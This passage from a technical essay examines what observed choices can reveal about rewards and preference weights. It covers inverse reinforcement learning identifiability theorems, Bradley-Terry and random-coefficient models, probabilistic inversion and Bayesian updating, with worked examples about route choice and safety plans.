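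Cao and colleagues show how much is left undetermined when the analyst knows a noisy policy π exactly. Choose any function v of the state, and exactly one reward produces π and has v as its value function:

f(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

Here T gives the transition probabilities, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and λ sets the amount of noise, as 1/β does. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. A city with 1,000 junctions and three exits at each has 3,000 rewards. The policy supplies only 2,000 independent numbers, because the three probabilities at each junction must sum to one. The remaining 1,000 unknowns are the values of v.

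The additive model removes most of this freedom. It requires the reward to be a weighted sum of a few known features, and most potentials would produce a reward that isn't. Cao and colleagues' formula implies that one noisy policy determines the weights unless some combination of the features is itself a shaping term. For example, suppose an analyst scores each step by "progress", defined as the distance to the destination before the step minus γ times the distance after it. The discounted total is then the initial distance for every route that arrives, so the weight the driver puts on progress doesn't affect her behaviour and can't be inferred from her routes.

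### Changing the environment

Observing the same person in different circumstances can resolve some of these ambiguities. Amin and Singh divide them into two kinds. Representational ambiguities concern only the unit and origin of the reward, and no experiment can remove them. Experimental ambiguities arise because a particular environment doesn't force the agent to reveal enough. If an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x, and square y lies on that path, nobody can tell whether she also values y. Moving the walls so that x is far away and y is close can settle it.

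Amin and Singh prove that experiments can remove the second kind of ambiguity completely under four conditions. The agent behaves optimally, her reward depends only on the state, it isn't the same in every state, and the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities on a fixed set of d states. The procedure is as follows:

1. Offer the agent direct choices between pairs of states, many pairs at once, to find the best and the worst state.
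2. For every other state, let her choose between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α.
3. Adjust each α by repeated halving until she is nearly indifferent. With the worst reward set to 0 and the best to 1, the reward of the state is then about 1 − α.

The number of experiments needed to estimate the reward of each of d states to within ε grows only as log(d/ε). With 100 states and ε = 0.01, about 20 experiments are enough, because each one tests many states at once. A constant reward is the only one that no experiment can rule out.

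Experimenters can rarely control the world so completely, and Amin and Singh also study an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10 by 10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the best of many attempts still misestimated the reward of at least one square by more than 5.

Cao and colleagues need only two environments, because they assume a noisy agent and a known λ. They consider two agents with the same reward but different discount factors (γ and γ̃) or transition probabilities (T and T̃). The two environments must be "value-distinguishing". This means that if two functions x and y of the state satisfy

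x(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) x(s′) = y(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) y(s′)

for every state s and action a, at least one of them must be constant. The two policies then determine the reward up to an added constant, if any reward explains both. The unit is no longer free because λ fixes it.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition a computer can check. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ_1T_a¹ and I − γ_2T_a² side by side, where T_a¹ and T_a² hold the transition probabilities for that action in the two environments. They then stack the results for all the actions. With |S| states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. If the reward is a weighted sum of d linearly independent features, the matrix gains d columns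 for them and some further rows. If some combination of the features is constant, the required rank becomes 2|S| + d − 1. If none is, a rank of 2|S| + d is enough to recover the reward exactly.

If only the discount factor differs, the condition is simpler. Subtracting every other action's transition matrix from the first action's and stacking the differences must give a matrix of rank |S| − 1. This means that for any quantity that varies across states, there must be a state in which the choice of action changes its expected value at the next step. Rolland and colleagues note that the same condition lets an analyst identify a reward from a single policy if the reward depends only on the state.

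The driver's network fails this test. It has four places, so the rank would have to be 3, but it is 1 because the only real choice is at home, between the bridge and the tunnel. A second discount factor can still rule out some of the wrong rewards. At γ = 0.95, the original reward gives −4.85 for the bridge and −4.95 for the tunnel, so the driver still prefers the bridge. The shaped reward gives −5.35 for the bridge, so under that reward she would take the tunnel.

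Rolland and colleagues also prove that if the state includes a variable that depends only on its own past, such as the weather, the whole reward cannot be identified from any number of agents or environments. A driver may hate rain, but it rains equally often whichever road she takes, so a penalty for rain lowers the value of every route by the same amount. Her choices could still reveal that she dislikes driving over the bridge in the rain.

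These theorems are hard to apply to people. An analyst can't easily change someone's discount factor, and comparing two people with different discount factors requires assuming that they have the same values, when whether they do is often what the analyst wants to find out. Observing one person in two environments avoids that assumption. But both theorems assume that the policies and transition probabilities are known exactly, and Rolland and colleagues warn that a matrix's rank is very sensitive to small errors in its entries.

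### When the remaining ambiguity matters

Data may not identify a single reward, because different rewards can produce the same data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assess this ambiguity by what the reward will be used for. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use, such as finding the best policy, if any two rewards that would produce the same data also lead to the same result.

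By this standard, noisy behaviour of a known form is very informative. Skalse and Abate prove that such behaviour determines the reward up to potential-based shaping and shifts of reward between an action's possible results that keep the action's average reward the same. Neither change affects how the reward ranks policies in the same environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adds that the behaviour also determines how much better one policy is than another.

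Optimal behaviour reveals less. Knowing every optimal action in every state generally doesn't determine how the person would rank the other policies. An analyst who sees the person take only one of several equally good actions can't be sure which policies are optimal either.

The guarantees also fail when the environment changes. Suppose crossing the bridge has a reward of −1 when traffic is clear and −3 when it is jammed, and each happens half the time, so the average is −2. Rewards of −4 for clear traffic and 0 for a jam have the same average and fit the driver's behaviour equally well. If roadworks raise the chance of a jam to 90%, the averages become −2.8 and −0.4. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, some of the rewards that fit the old behaviour are as far apart as their measure of distance allows. The same holds for any change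 in the discount factor, if actions affect what happens next.

This is a worst case over every possible reward function, including implausible ones, such as one that favors traffic jams. An analyst who scores outcomes on a few known criteria and requires non-negative weights has excluded many of these. The theorem is more worrying when a large neural network learns the reward with few restrictions.

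The same approach applies to the person who picked A from the three plans, whose weight on safety, w, can be anywhere above 0.6. A new plan that scores (0.4, 0.8) is worth 0.8 − 0.4w to her. She prefers A whenever w is above 0.57, so the analyst can predict her choice without knowing more about w. A plan that scores (0.9, 0.5) is worth 0.5 + 0.4w, and A beats it only if w is above 0.83, so to predict that choice the analyst has to ask her another question or adopt a rule for choosing a weight from the cell.

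## What a population's answers can determine

An analyst can keep narrowing down one person's weights by asking that person more questions. Most surveys ask many people a few questions each, and the analyst wants to know how the weights are distributed among them. The percentages for plans A, B and C fit two very different populations. Probabilistic inversion gives a divided population in which nobody errs, while the Bradley-Terry fit gives one in which everyone acts like the same noisy judge.

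### Telling camps from noise

Suppose the analyst asks respondents to pick one plan from all three. In the divided population, 10% pick C, because only people with w between 0.4 and 0.6 value it most. For the single noisy judge, the Bradley-Terry model extends to three options by giving each plan a share proportional to e^(βu). The share of C is then

e^(2.01 × 0.6) / (2e^(2.01 × 0.5) + e^(2.01 × 0.6)) ≈ 0.38

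The normally distributed errors in Thurstone's model also give 38%. The analyst would expect about 5 of 50 respondents to choose C in the first case and 19 in the second.

Asking each person "A or B?" twice also distinguishes a divided population from a population of noisy judges. In a divided population, everyone gives the same answer both times. Noisy judges in effect toss a coin each time, so about half of them switch. If ten people all repeat their first answer, noise is a poor explanation, because ten noisy judges would all do that in only 1 in 1,024 surveys.

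If the survey kept each person's three answers together, the analyst may be able to tell the noisy judge from the divided population without asking a new question. No weight produces circular answers or puts C last. With the noisy judge, about 25% of respondents give circular answers and another 20% put C last, so about 45% of the answer sheets fit no weight. In the divided population, every answer sheet fits some weight.

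These tests don't all measure the same thing. In a third population, each person's weight might be redrawn every morning from the distribution that probabilistic inversion found. On any single day, this population would be indistinguishable from the divided one. Its members' disagreements wouldn't last, but detecting this would require asking the same people the same question again on another day.

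| | Pick C from all three | Three answers that fit no weight | Switch on "A or B?" on another day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting camps, no errors | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| One shared weight, frequent errors | 38% | 45% | 50% |
| Weights that change overnight, no errors | 10% | 0% | 50% |

### Red buses and blue buses

The noisy judge picks C so often because the Bradley-Terry model has a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. The judge's odds of choosing A over C are 45:55 with or without B. In the divided population, adding B changes the odds from 45:55 to 45:10, because most people who prefer C to A like B even more.

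Neslo discusses the best-known objection to IIA, an example from the economist Gérard Debreu. Half of a town's commuters drive and half take the bus. The bus company then paints half of its buses red and the other half blue. If nobody cares about the colour, half of the commuters should still drive. But IIA requires the odds between car and red bus to stay even, as they were before the repainting, and the same goes for the blue bus. IIA therefore predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option, which raises the buses' combined share from 50% to 67%.

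Neslo blames the paradox on confusing a population split into two camps, each firmly preferring one colour, with a population in which nobody cares about colour and everyone picks one at random. Neslo fits both cases by probabilistic inversion, with half of the commuters preferring the car to either bus. The car's share is 33% if colour preferences are strict and 50% if everyone is indifferent to colour.

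The distinction explains only part of the paradox. Suppose half of the commuters very slightly prefer red, the other half very slightly prefer blue, and all of them otherwise regard the two buses as equivalent. All preferences are now strict and all three comparisons still split 50/50, yet 50% still choose the car. Now suppose instead that half of the commuters rank red first, the car second and blue last, while the rest rank blue first, the car second and red last. The comparisons split evenly again, but nobody ranks the car first. The pairwise percentages are therefore consistent with any share for the car between 0 and 50%. Neslo's 33% depends on a starting distribution in which the values of the two buses are independent.

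Neslo also argues that IIA holds when commuters are individually indifferent between the two buses. This is true only if a tie counts as choosing both buses. If the company counts tickets instead, adding the blue bus changes the odds of car to red bus from 1:1 to 2:1.

Indifference also restricts a person's other answers. In another of Neslo's scenarios, everyone is indifferent between two bus lines, but 60% prefer the car to the first line and 80% prefer it to the second. Neslo treats this as feasible and reports a share of 80% for the car. But someone who values the two lines equally must rank the car the same way against both, so no population of consistent people can prefer the car at 60% against one line and 80% against the other.

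Neslo cites a test for indifference from the statistician Leonard Savage, which adds a tiny bonus to the option a person turned down. If plan B gains 0.01 on safety, everyone who was indifferent between A and B will now choose B, while someone with w = 0.8 will stay with A. Neslo's simpler advice is to let people say they are indifferent.

### What forced choices hide

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines what such data encode and when a Bradley-Terry model can represent that information. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out which populations could produce one such percentage.

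Score a person's answer as +1 if she prefers the first option, −1 if she prefers the second, and 0 if she has no strict preference. Imagine asking her many times. Let m be her average answer, and a the share of occasions on which she has no strict preference. Three numbers then describe the population's view of the question:

- μ, the average of m across people, gives the direction of preference
- τ, the variance of m across people, measures lasting disagreement
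- α, the average of a across people, measures hidden indifference

Suppose the survey forces a choice, and people without a preference toss a fair coin. The share choosing the first option is then (1 + μ)/2, whatever τ and α are. Forced choices from anonymous respondents thus determine μ and only restrict the other two:

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The first limit holds because someone who lacks a preference on a share a of occasions can't have an average answer m larger than 1 − a in either direction. The second holds because m² is never larger than |m|, so it is also at most 1 − a, and the average of m² is τ + μ². Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination within these limits describes some possible population.

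When 45% choose A over C, μ is −0.1. Lasting disagreement can then be anything from 0, as for the noisy judge, to 0.99, as in the divided population. Hidden indifference can be as high as 0.9, because 45% would also choose A if 90% of people didn't care and chose by coin toss while the other 10% firmly preferred C.

Asking the same person twice determines τ. If her two answers are independent apart from her own tendency m, the average of their product is m² for her and τ + μ² for the population. Subtracting μ² gives

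τ = Cov(first answer, second answer)

τ can also be calculated without coding the answers. The chance that two different people disagree, minus the chance that one person changes her answer when asked again, is τ/2. For A and C, two different people disagree 49.5% of the time. If individuals switch on 20% of repeats, the difference is 29.5 points, so τ is 0.59, and the population has both lasting disagreement and a good deal of noise.

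Repeating a question doesn't reveal indifference, because someone who answers by tossing a coin switches as often as someone who has a preference but errs half the time. Indifference can be measured by adding an "abstain" option. The share of people who abstain is α, and the share who choose the first option minus the share who choose the second is μ. Abstentions give no information about τ, so the analyst needs both repeated questions and questions with an "abstain" option to learn all three numbers.

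Real respondents may break the assumptions. Someone who remembers her first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which makes the disagreement look more lasting than it is. Someone without a preference may pick the first option listed. Saravanan and colleagues chose the fair coin because it is the most favorable case for forced choices, and a biased coin would also confound μ and α. They point out that people may abstain because they find the options tied, refuse to choose or cannot compare them. Lasting disagreement may come from different readings of the question instead of different values.

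The evidence so far comes only from simulations. Saravanan and colleagues simulated questions with high τ, with high α, and with neither, and matched the forced-choice percentages across the three groups. A classifier that used only forced choices did little better than guessing. It identified lasting disagreement when given repeats and indifference when given abstentions, but it needed both to sort all three groups reliably. The simulated people satisfied every assumption of the theorem, so these results check the mathematics but don't show whether the method works on real people.

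The simulations used at most 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with an abstain option per question, plus 512 ordinary answers. The guarantee that Saravanan and colleagues prove requires about 9,100 repeated pairs and 36,300 ordinary answers for a 95% chance of success on one such question.

Some surveys already repeat comparisons. Neslo's health study put certain pairs of health states in two of its ranking groups to screen out respondents who reversed their order. An analyst could use the same reversals to estimate how much of the disagreement among respondents is lasting, although a person may also reverse a pair because the other states in the group have changed.

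Two answers per person determine only the average and the variance of people's tendencies. Suppose half of a population chooses A over B 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. In a second population, 18% always choose A, 18% always choose B, and 64% toss a coin. Both have μ = 0 and τ = 0.36, and even three answers per person follow the same distribution in both. With four answers, the share who give the same answer every time is 41% in the first population and 44% in the second. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs, for any fixed number of repeats, two populations whose answers follow the same distribution, even when everyone's errors follow the Bradley-Terry model. The average that decides which option should rank higher has opposite signs in the two populations.

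### How varied scores reveal the distribution

The theorem on forced choices treats each question alone. The additive model connects the questions, so an analyst can learn much more from anonymous people who each answer only one. If nobody errs, the share of people who prefer A to a plan scoring (k, k) equals the share with w above k. The analyst can therefore trace out the whole distribution of weights by asking different people about different values of k. At k = 0.6, that share is 45%. The population fitted by probabilistic inversion predicts 22.5% at k = 0.8, but the original survey is consistent with any figure from 0 to 45%, so the new question adds information.

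Errors complicate this because they can look like differences in weights. A single judge with w = 0.5 and β = 20 would give practically the same percentages at every k as a noise-free population whose weights follow a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of 0.09. The analyst can tell the two apart by halving every score. People who never err will answer as before, because their weights still favour the same plan, but the noisy judge will err more often because less is at stake. If β stays the same, her chance of choosing A at k = 0.6 rises from 12% to 27%.

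Dominated options also help distinguish a noisy judge from a divided population. A plan that scores (1, 1) is at least as good as A for anyone with non-negative weights, and better for anyone who cares at all about cost. Offered both, the noisy judge from the original survey would still choose A 27% of the time, while the divided population never would.

Economists call choice models in which the weights vary between people random-coefficient models. Gautier and Kitamura (2009), in *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models*, study how to recover the distribution for any number of criteria, without assuming that it has a particular shape. Each comparison divides the space of weight vectors with a plane, and the share of people who choose the first option is the share on one side of it. Three conditions make the distribution identifiable:

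- People's weights are independent of the scores in the questions they get.
- The scores vary over an unlimited range, in every direction.
- All weight vectors lie in one half of the space, as they do if one weight has the same sign for everybody.

The third condition excludes populations that contain both weights w and their opposite, −w. A person with weights w and a person with weights −w choose opposite options in any comparison without a tie. Adding equal numbers of both to a population that splits 50/50 on every comparison therefore changes no percentage. The condition holds automatically when all weights are non-negative.

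The second condition is harder to meet because it rules out bounded scores and short lists of options. Gautier and Kitamura need it partly because their model has a constant term that varies between people and includes their momentary errors. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) assumes people make no errors, but it still requires that, for any direction, the analyst can find a pair of options whose scores differ in approximately that direction. Plans A, B and C form only three pairs, so they can't meet this requirement.

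Even when the distribution is identifiable, small errors in the percentages can cause large errors in the estimate. Suppose 1,000 people compare A with a plan scoring (0.6, 0.6), and another 1,000 compare it with one scoring (0.65, 0.65). In the fitted population, A's share falls by 5.6 percentage points. The sampling error in that difference is about 2.2 points, so the estimated number of people with weights between 0.6 and 0.65 is uncertain by about 40%. A finer grid of questions increases this uncertainty unless the analyst smooths the result, as Gautier and Kitamura do.

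### Why a third option helps

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) considers people who make Bradley-Terry errors and answer one question each. It proves that choices between two options don't in general determine how weights are distributed across the population, however many people answer, but that choices from three options can.

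The proof uses mirror images again. Suppose half of the population has θ (the weights multiplied by β) and the other half has −θ. For every pair of options, the first half's chance of choosing one is the second half's chance of choosing the other, so every comparison splits 50/50, whatever θ is. This shows that pairwise comparisons are not enough in general, but it is a weak objection to using them when everyone agrees that more safety is better, because non-negative weights rule out −θ.

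To see what the third option adds, let t be the amount by which a person values one option above the others, multiplied by β, and let the others be equally good. Her chance of choosing it is

two options: 1/2 + t/4 − t³/48 + …

three options: 1/3 + 2t/9 + t²/27 − …

If t is +2 for half of the population and −2 for the other half, the terms in t and t³ average to zero but the term in t² does not. With two options, the average choice probability is 50%, the same as if nobody cared. With three, the spread of weights raises it to 42.5%, from the 33.3% it would be if nobody cared.

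The general theorem comes from Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*. Chidambaram and colleagues restate it with four conditions:

1. There are at least three options to choose from.
2. The options' scores vary freely in every direction, at least within a small region around zero.
3. People's weights are independent of the scores they see.
4. The averages of the powers of θ are finite and don't grow too fast, so that together they determine the distribution. The normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.

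Respondents only need to name their favourite, not rank all three. The scores also don't have to cover an unlimited range, as Gautier and Kitamura require. But the assumption about errors is stronger, because they must follow the logistic formula exactly. The third condition can also fail, for example if coastal residents care more about safety and planners show them safer plans than they show everyone else.

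Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated user chose once between short self-descriptions such as "act wild and crazy", and an algorithm sorted the users into groups while training a language model for each group. The table shows how often the best model for each personality ranked options as that personality would.

| Personality | Choices from two | Choices from three | Trained with known personalities |
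|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51.5% | 58.4% | 76.0% |
| Its opposite | 55.0% | 58.4% | 77.3% |
| Third | 65.1% | 63.4% | 71.0% |

The third option helped with the two opposites, where pairs fail according to the theory, but the results were still far below those with known personalities. The simulated users also made exactly the kind of errors that the theorem assumes.

An analyst can instead determine each person's weights directly by asking her enough varied pairwise questions. This is feasible with two criteria, but Chidambaram and colleagues consider it impractical for language models, whose responses differ in very many features.

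### Assuming a few groups

Pairwise comparisons are more informative if the analyst assumes that the population consists of a few groups. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, study two groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry strengths. They prove that the pairwise percentages almost always determine both groups' strengths and sizes if there are at least five options. The exceptions have measure zero, like a line in a plane. They include two mirror-image groups of equal size, so the result doesn't contradict Chidambaram and colleagues.

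Counting equations and unknowns shows why five options are needed. With n options, each group has n − 1 free strengths, because only ratios matter, and the size of the first group is one more unknown. The total is 2n − 1 unknowns, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs:

| Options | Unknowns | Pairwise percentages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 |

Choices from three options give more information than choices between two. Four options form four sets of three, and each set gives two independent percentages, which makes eight percentages for seven unknowns. Zhang and colleagues prove that four options are enough when people choose from sets of three, and also when they rank all the options.

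The theorem doesn't automatically cover groups whose strengths come from a weighted sum of a few criteria. Such groups are a small subset of all possible groups, and they could in principle all be among the theorem's exceptions. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the analyst knows every percentage exactly. Two groups that are nearly mirror images satisfy the theorem, but nearly all of their comparisons are close to 50/50, so an analyst using an ordinary survey could not distinguish them from a population of indifferent people.

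## How each method chooses among weights that fit equally well

If nobody errs, the survey about plans A, B and C determines how many people are in each response cell, but not where in the cell they are. The 45% with a weight on safety above 0.6 could all be at 0.61 or all at 1. The standard deviation of w across the population is about 0.09 if everyone is as close to w = 0.5 as their answers allow, and about 0.48 if everyone is as far from it as their answers allow. The average of w can be anywhere from about 0.32 to 0.68. Each method therefore needs a rule for choosing among the weights that fit.

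### What the starting distribution decides

Probabilistic inversion chooses the population closest to its starting distribution. IPF multiplies the probabilities of all samples in a response cell by the same factors, and PARFUM averages such steps, so both preserve the shape of the starting distribution within each cell.

The same result follows from relative information, whatever algorithm the analyst uses. Let P_k and Q_k be the probabilities of cell k before and after the fit, and let p_k and q_k be the distributions inside it. Then

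I(q | p) = Σ_k Q_k ln(Q_k / P_k) + Σ_k Q_k I(q_k | p_k)

The survey restricts only the Q_k. The second sum is never negative and is zero only if q_k equals p_k in every cell that contains anyone, so the closest distribution keeps the starting distribution's shape inside each cell.

The table shows what four starting distributions make of the same survey. All four reproduce its percentages exactly.

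| Starting distribution of w | Standard deviation at the start | Standard deviation after fitting | Share who would choose A over a plan scoring (0.8, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular, with its peak at 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 11% |
| Two uniform random numbers, divided by their sum | 0.24 | 0.28 | 17% |
| Uniform | 0.29 | 0.31 | 22.5% |
| Arcsine, which favours the extremes | 0.35 | 0.36 | 30% |

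The survey can't show which of these is right, because every population that fits is the solution for some start. (If the analyst starts from a population that already fits, nothing changes.)

This survey determines the probability of every cell, so the starting distribution affects only the shape inside each cell. With fewer questions, it would also affect the share of people in each cell. If the survey had not asked about B and C, the estimated share of people who prefer B to C would have been 40% with the uniform start and 32% with the triangular start, compared with the actual 45%.

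Asking more questions makes the result depend less on the starting distribution. Suppose a second survey finds that 22.5% prefer A to a plan scoring (0.8, 0.8), and another 22.5% prefer B to it. The standard deviation must then be between 0.21 and 0.39. Starting from the uniform distribution still gives 0.31, but starting from the triangular one now gives 0.28, up from 0.24.

### What counts as uninformative

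Bucura (2008), in a thesis on ranking animal-borne diseases, allows any starting distribution whose predictions cover all the observed answers. Neslo and Cooke also note that an analyst could start from a distribution other than the uniform one. In practice, analysts usually choose a uniform distribution and call it diffuse or non-informative.

When weights must sum to one, treating every set of non-negative weights as equally likely makes it rare for one weight to dominate. With n criteria, the chance that a given weight exceeds one half is (1/2)^(n−1). With nine criteria, the chance that any of them has more than half of the total is 9/256, or 3.5%. Yet in the studies of homes by Morris and colleagues, which also used nine attributes, about half of the participants relied on a single one. Drawing nine uniform random numbers and dividing each by their sum makes a dominant weight rarer still,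 at one in 40,320. A hundred thousand samples would contain two or three such cases, which is too few to reweight. An analyst who thinks that some people care mainly about one thing should add samples with a dominant weight to the initial set.

A uniform start also depends on how the analyst lists the criteria. Suppose the planners split cost into building and maintenance, and each plan scores the same on both. A uniform start over the three weights gives safety an average weight of 1/3 instead of 1/2. After fitting the same survey answers, the average weight on safety is 0.46 instead of 0.50.

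Bucura, like Kurowicka and colleagues, draws each coefficient independently between 0 and 1 and doesn't require the coefficients to sum to one. Because rankings don't determine the overall size of the coefficients, only comparisons between them are meaningful, and a coefficient that stays near its starting average of 0.5 may still matter. Bucura shows this with invented judgments about four scenarios with three attributes. The fitted averages are 0.35, 0.65 and 0.50, and the distribution of the third coefficient hardly changes from the start. But 20% of the invented experts prefer the first scenario to the second, and without the third attribute the second would score higher for all of them.

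Some models also assume that the values of different options are independent. Neslo considers a population in which 80% prefer one option to another, with a uniform starting distribution for both values. The distribution closest to the starting one that fits this preference has a relative information of 0.19 and a correlation of 0.14 between the two values. Requiring independence raises the relative information to 0.31, so this assumption moves the distribution further from the starting one than the data require.

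### Consistent and ordinary Bayesian updating

Butler, Jakeman and Wildey (2017), in *A Consistent Bayesian Formulation for Stochastic Inverse Problems Based on Push-forward Measures*, arrive at the same treatment of cells from Bayesian statistics. In the notation used here, their formula is

final(w) = start(w) × observed(G(w)) / predicted(G(w))

where G(w) is the ranking that a person with weight w gives, "observed" is its share in the survey, and "predicted" is its share under the starting distribution. For someone at w = 0.7, the density is 1 × 0.45/0.40 = 1.125, as it was with IPF.

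The derivation uses the rule P(B) = P(B | A) P(A), where B is a small region of weights and A is the whole cell that contains it. The survey provides P(A) but no information about P(B | A), so Butler and colleagues take P(B | A) from the starting distribution, which they call the prior. They call the method consistent because its result, passed through the forward map, reproduces the observed distribution. They also prove that the method is stable, in the sense that, for a given starting distribution, an error in the observed shares causes an error of the same total size in the fitted distribution.

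Ordinary Bayesian updating, as in preference learning, answers a different question. In the survey, 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% are population shares, so 10% of people are in the two middle cells. Now suppose the analyst wants to know about one person, Ann, and has only a smudged copy of her ranking. The marks on the paper are nine times as likely if she wrote BCA or ACB as if she wrote CBA or CAB, so the same four numbers can serve as likelihoods. Multiplying them by the cells' probabilities under the uniform prior gives 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 for each outer cell and 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 for each middle one. After rescaling, the probability that Ann is in a middle cell is only 2.7%.

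Both answers are right. Middle rankings were uncommon under the prior, which is relevant to what Ann probably wrote. For the population, the survey results already include the people with middle rankings, so it would be a mistake to reduce their share because such rankings were uncommon under the prior. Consistent updating produces a distribution of weights that reproduces an observed distribution, while ordinary updating uses evidence to revise beliefs about an unknown quantity. Woodbury, of the University of Manitoba, draws a related distinction between methods that minimise relative entropy, which take averages as their data, and Bayesian methods, which take individual sample values. A survey percentage is an average of yes-or-no answers.

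Butler and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parameter λ that is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and a model that outputs λ^5. Half the possible values of λ give an output within about 0.03 of zero. The observed outputs are centred on 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Consistent updating closely reproduces that distribution, while ordinary updating gives a blend of it and the output distribution implied by the prior. If the model outputs λ itself, the two methods agree, because a uniform prior then implies uniform outputs.

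They recommend the consistent method when the aim is to reproduce an observed distribution, and ordinary updating when the prior is more reliable than the data. The second case matters for small surveys because the consistent formula treats 45% as exact whether 20 people answered or 20,000. An analyst can first use ordinary updating to find which sets of population shares are plausible, then apply the consistent formula to each. A larger survey would reduce uncertainty about how many people are in each cell, but not about where they are within it.

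### Penalties, priors and networks

Preference learning methods often choose among equally good fits by penalising large weights, which is called regularisation. In the earlier example, safety and wildlife scores rise together across the plans, so the answers show only that the two weights add up to 0.7. A small penalty on the sum of the squared weights, equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero, selects an even split of 0.35 each. With these weights, the person would slightly prefer plan E to the concrete wall G, which scores 0.4 higher on safety and 0.5 lower on wildlife (0.4 × 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.35 = −0.035).

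If the analyst halves every wildlife score, as a change of units would, the same penalty selects weights equivalent to 0.56 for safety and 0.14 for wildlife on the original scale. The prediction switches to G, by a margin of 0.154, even though the answers and the quality of the fit are unchanged. A Bayesian analyst who considers every split of the 0.7 equally likely would report a 44% chance that the person prefers G, which better describes what the answers show.

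Reward models have no named weights to penalise in this way. Many functions fit the training labels about equally well, and which one a network learns depends on its architecture, initial parameters and length of training. Two networks can rank every labelled pair the same way and still rank a new kind of response differently, just as the two splits differ about the wall.

### Margins, entropy and noise

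Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem with the person who picked A from the three plans. Her weight on safety could be anything above 0.6, and she would prefer A to a new plan scoring (0.9, 0.5) only if it is above 0.83. Different selection rules make different predictions:

| Rule | Recovered w | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|
| Largest margin over the rejected plans | 1 | A |
| Maximum entropy, with a fixed noise parameter | 1 | A |
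| Average of w above 0.6, uniform prior | 0.80 | New plan |
| Average of w above 0.6, triangular prior | 0.73 | New plan |
| As close to equal weights as possible | 0.60 | New plan |

Maximum entropy gives a safety weight of 1 because raising that weight makes A more probable at any level of noise. If she makes 20 choices and picks C once, the result depends on the noise the analyst assumes. With β = 10, the best-fitting w is 0.90, so the model predicts A. With β = 20, it is 0.75, and the model predicts the new plan. Estimating β from the same choices doesn't help, because the likelihood keeps rising as β grows and w falls towards 0.6.

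Preferring simple explanations is not enough to identify the weights. Skalse and Abate cite a result from Armstrong and Mindermann, who studied algorithms that learn a person's reward and her way of making decisions from the same data. Even if the algorithm favours the simplest combination of the two, some degenerate solutions always remain. For instance, someone who always picks the plan she values least makes the same choices as someone who always picks the plan she values most, if their weights all have opposite signs.

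### Reporting every weight that fits

The alternative, which decision analysts call robust ordinal regression, is to keep all the compatible weights and report only the conclusions that hold for all of them. One option is necessarily preferred to another if every compatible value function gives it at least as high a value, and possibly preferred if at least one does. With a weighted sum, the analyst only has to check the corners of the response cell, because the difference in value between two options is linear in the weights.

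For the person who picked A, the corners are w = 0.6 and w = 1. A beats a plan scoring (0.4, 0.8) at both corners, so she necessarily prefers A to that plan. A beats the plan scoring (0.9, 0.5) only at w = 1, so she possibly prefers A to that one.

Brunelli, Liang and Rezaei (2024), in *Best-Worst Disaggregation*, object that this kind of analysis often fails to produce a complete ranking or even a best option, and that many users want one precise answer. They are discussing the UTA methods, which infer the scores as well as the weights from an expert's ranking and so have many more free numbers. With five criteria and a curve of four straight pieces for each, there are 19, compared with four when the scores are known. Some researchers choose the solution with the smoothest curves, but Brunelli and colleagues consider this too technical for many practitioners. In their own method, the expert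 compares alternatives numerically with the best and worst ones, and the analyst reports the highest and lowest rank each alternative could have. Their objection is fair when nobody can ask the expert anything more. Otherwise, a gap in the ranking is useful because it shows the analyst which comparison to ask about next.

As a compromise, stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis samples weights from the cell and reports how often each option comes first. Compared with the plan scoring (0.9, 0.5), A comes first 42% of the time with uniform sampling and 17% with the triangular distribution, so the result again depends on the starting distribution. In inverse reinforcement learning, the counterpart of robust ordinal regression is to report the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that explains the behaviour except the one that is zero everywhere.

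An analyst can treat populations in the same way. In every error-free population that fits the original survey, between 45% and 50% prefer A to the plan scoring (0.4, 0.8), and at most 45% prefer A to the plan scoring (0.8, 0.8). A therefore can't win a majority against either plan.

A decision based on average value is less secure. The average value of A equals the average of w, which could be as high as 0.68, while C is worth 0.6 to everybody. A is therefore best in some of the populations that fit the survey, and C is best in others. All four starting distributions in the first table would have favoured C, because each is symmetrical around 0.5. Since a handful of plausible starting distributions may all share the same bias, an analyst has to look for the most extreme populations that fit the survey to find out whether a decision depends on the starting distribution.

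## Judgments that no set of weights can reproduce

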